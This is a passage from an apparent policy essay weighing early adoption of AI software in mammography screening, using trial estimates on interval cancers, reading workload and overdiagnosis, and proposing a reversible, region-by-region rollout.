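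For every million women screened, MASAI's best estimate is that the software would lead to 210 fewer interval cancers and about 880,000 fewer readings. A country that screens a million women a year would forgo these benefits each year it delays adoption. But the data are also consistent with 320 more interval cancers. The software would also find about 1,400 additional cancers, some of which would never have caused harm, so adopting it early would mean treating some women unnecessarily.

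A shortage of radiologists strengthens the case for software, though by less than the software's advocates tend to suggest. Suppose a region's radiologists can manage 20,000 readings a year. With double reading, they can screen 10,000 women and find 50 cancers. With software as the second reader, they can screen 20,000 and find about 104. Most of that gain comes from screening more women, because with a single radiologist reading each case and no software, they could also screen 20,000 and, at the rates in AIMS, would find about 94. Adding the software finds about ten more cancers and avoids about 160 needless recalls, though some of the radiologists' time would have to go to arbitration. Where the alternative is no screening at all, even software alone, with a panel to review the cases it flags, might be worth having, provided that somebody can do the biopsies and treat the cancers.

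Starting early is also less risky if a programme can go back. It can switch off prompts the same day, but it can return to using second readers only while they are still employed and in practice, which may be only a few years. A country short of radiologists could reasonably begin by using software as a second reader or for sorting, and introduce it region by region in random order, so that the regions still waiting serve as a comparison. Clearing women without any radiologist can wait for the follow-up, since using software as a second reader or for sorting already saves close to half of the readings.
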